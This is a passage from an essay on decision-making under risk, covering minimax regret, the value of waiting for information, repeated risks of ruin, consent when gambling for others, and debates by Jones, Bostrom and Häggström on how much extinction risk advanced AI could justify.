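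Comparing likelihoods is more useful, and it doesn't always require numbers. Stefánsson imagines a decision-maker considering solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight. She has some reason to think it would make a warming catastrophe less likely, but she also thinks something so new might cause an unforeseen disaster. She may still judge that the reduction in the first risk outweighs the increase in the second, even if she can't quantify either.

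Minimax regret is another candidate, since it counts the benefits lost by taking a precaution. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Hansson, a lake is dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. The lake's death is worth −12 and the harm to the animals −5.

| | Only iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
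|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin we do nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if we add the iron. Under minimax regret we add the iron, because the largest regret is 5 from adding it and 7 from doing nothing. Hansson thinks maximin gives the precautionary answer, since precaution means avoiding the worst case. But here again, a state that is bad under every option determines the maximin choice, and the chance to save the lake has no effect on it. If we had probabilities, we should add the iron when the chance that only iron will save the lake is above 5/12.

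### The value of waiting

Often a person doesn't have to accept or decline today. In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that someone could develop now or later. Development is irreversible, but leaving the area alone keeps both options open. They showed that if better information is on its way, developing now has an added disadvantage because it gives up the chance to use that information. This is true even for someone who wants only the highest expected value, regardless of risk.

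Suppose the chance of W is 0.8. Accepting the gamble now is worth 80 − 200 = −120, and declining is worth 0. If the person can learn the state before deciding, she will accept in the good state and decline in the bad one, which is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80.

| Chance of W | Accept now | Decline | Learn first | Gain from learning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −450 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.80 | −120 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
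| 10/11 | 0 | 0 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 0 | 95 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 89 | 0 | 99 | 10 |

The gain from waiting is largest at the break-even probability, where she has the least idea what to do, but it is positive at every probability between 0 and 1. If she learns the truth before choosing, she gets W in the good state and S in the bad one. This dominates accepting now, which yields U in the bad state, and declining now, which yields only S in the good one. So if waiting is free and the truth will come out, she doesn't need to know the odds to see that she should wait.

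Those are demanding conditions. Waiting is useless if nothing she learns could change her mind. Suppose the chance of W is 0.8, so the odds on the good state are four to one, and she needs ten to one. If a test is right 70 per cent of the time in either state, a good result raises the odds only to about 9.3 to one. She declines whatever it shows, and the test is worth nothing. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, a good result raises the odds to 16 to one, and having the test is worth 24. (People with a set of priors may even pay to avoid free information, as in the example of the two lights.)

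Delay can also do harm. If the chance of W is 0.95 and W loses a tenth of its value each year, she should be willing to wait up to seven years for a definite answer, but no longer. The patient has less time. Suppose her operation has a 0.8 chance of success, so that operating now is worth −120. Learning the result in advance would let her skip an operation that would fail, but the illness would then leave her at −950, so waiting is worth 80 − 190 = −110, only 10 more than operating now. If the chance of dying while she waits is above about 1.1 per cent, she should have the operation now.

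The offer may also lapse while she waits. At a 0.95 chance of W, accepting now is worth 45, and waiting for the answer is worth 95 if the offer is still open. She should therefore wait unless the chance of losing the offer is above 50/95, or about 0.53. A deadline gives her a reason to hurry only if she would accept on today's evidence. At a 0.8 chance of W she would decline, so she loses nothing by waiting even if the offer disappears.

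People may also keep putting off a decision after they have good reason to act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water because, each time, a short delay seems better. Someone who plans to wait can guard against this by deciding in advance what evidence would make her accept and when she will stop looking for it.

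### Taking the same risk again

If a person takes a 1 per cent chance of ruin 100 times, and the results are independent, her chance of escaping every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Her chance of ruin is therefore about 63 per cent.

| Number of gambles | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Later successes can't make up for ruin, because ruin ends the series.

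This doesn't mean that she should refuse the first gamble. Suppose each success adds 100 to what she has, while ruin leaves her at −1,000 and wipes out everything she has won. If she has already won *G*, another round is worth

0.99 × (*G* + 100) − 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.99*G* + 89

This is more than *G* as long as *G* is below 8,900. So if she maximises expected utility, she will play 89 times, although doing so has a 59 per cent chance of ruining her. Many people would find that reckless. Some may doubt that the eightieth prize would mean as much to them as the first, in which case they should stop sooner. Others may object to the overall chance of ruin, and they would need a rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight.

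She shouldn't treat each round as though it were the only one. If she considers a 1 per cent risk acceptable, she has to specify whether she means per gamble or in total. If she wants to keep her total risk to 5 per cent over 100 gambles, each one may carry a risk of only about 0.05 per cent. It can be hard to decide which choices to include in the total. She can't list every dangerous road she will cross in her life, but she can usually tell whether she is about to make a habit of something.

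Unknown odds change the calculation. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the gamble is perfectly safe and that it carries a 2 per cent risk of ruin each round. Her estimate for a single round is still 1 per cent, but her chance of ruin over 100 rounds is half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 43 per cent, because she faces no risk if the gamble is safe. If she survives 50 rounds, her probability that the gamble is dangerous falls from 0.5 to about 0.27. She gets this evidence only by running the risk, however, so a safer way to test the gamble would be valuable.

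### Gambling for other people

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers should obviously refuse, but the driver at least asked them, and he would die in the crash too.

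Many people who gamble for others would not bear the worst case themselves. Suppose a factory owner gains 100 if a new process works, and if it fails, ten neighbors lose 100 each while the owner loses nothing. The break-even chance of success is 10/11 if we count everyone's gains and losses. It is 0 if we count only the owner's, so he should go ahead at any odds, even if he is careful and judges the probability correctly. Making him liable for the neighbors' losses raises his threshold to 10/11, provided he can afford to pay. If he would go bankrupt after paying 200, his threshold is only 2/3.

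Even if the total is positive, the neighbors can complain that he has risked their property for his own profit. Their agreement, perhaps in return for a share of the gains, would answer the complaint. Agreement seems especially important when nobody knows the odds. The owner could at least appeal to a shared fact if everyone knew that the chance of success was 0.99, but if reasonable estimates run from 0.5 to 0.99, he is imposing his own estimate, and perhaps his own attitude to risk, on people who could reasonably hold others. Buchak suggests assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk when we don't know someone's own, which is one way to respect these differences.

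Requiring everyone's agreement would be too strict. Häggström reports Hansson's dilemma that almost no large engineering project can go ahead if each affected person has a veto. Without vetoes, some people have to bear risks they never accepted, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't fit such projects well and that democratic approval should replace it.

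Consent becomes an even harder problem when refusing the gamble is also dangerous. A surgeon can't ask an unconscious patient for consent, and both operating and waiting may kill her. A rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid both options, just as strong precaution does. The surgeon has to judge what this patient would have wanted, and even a guess is better than treating inaction as her choice.

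### Risking extinction for the benefits of advanced AI

Some researchers think that AI much more capable than people could make everyone richer and healthier, or could kill everyone. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks what chance of extinction would be worth accepting. In the 2023 working-paper version, he supposes AI brings economic growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, which has no upper limit, people should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction. With a standard bounded utility function, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they shouldn't use it at all under either utility function.

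In a second model the risk comes all at once. With the same bounded utility, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7 per cent. If AI also halved the death rate, the justified risk would be 30 per cent, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

Bostrom counts only people now alive and compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes these people have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) goes well. On these numbers, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below one third. When people can wait for the technology to become safer, his models often favor a short pause just before full deployment.

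In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, what most people want, and whether they consent. Bostrom says that he set future generations aside deliberately and that his models don't by themselves support any policy. But the 97 per cent figure depends on leaving out future generations, and on treating 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. In his 2025 paper, Häggström also warns that if developers accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction each time they release a new model, extinction becomes more likely than survival after 35 releases.
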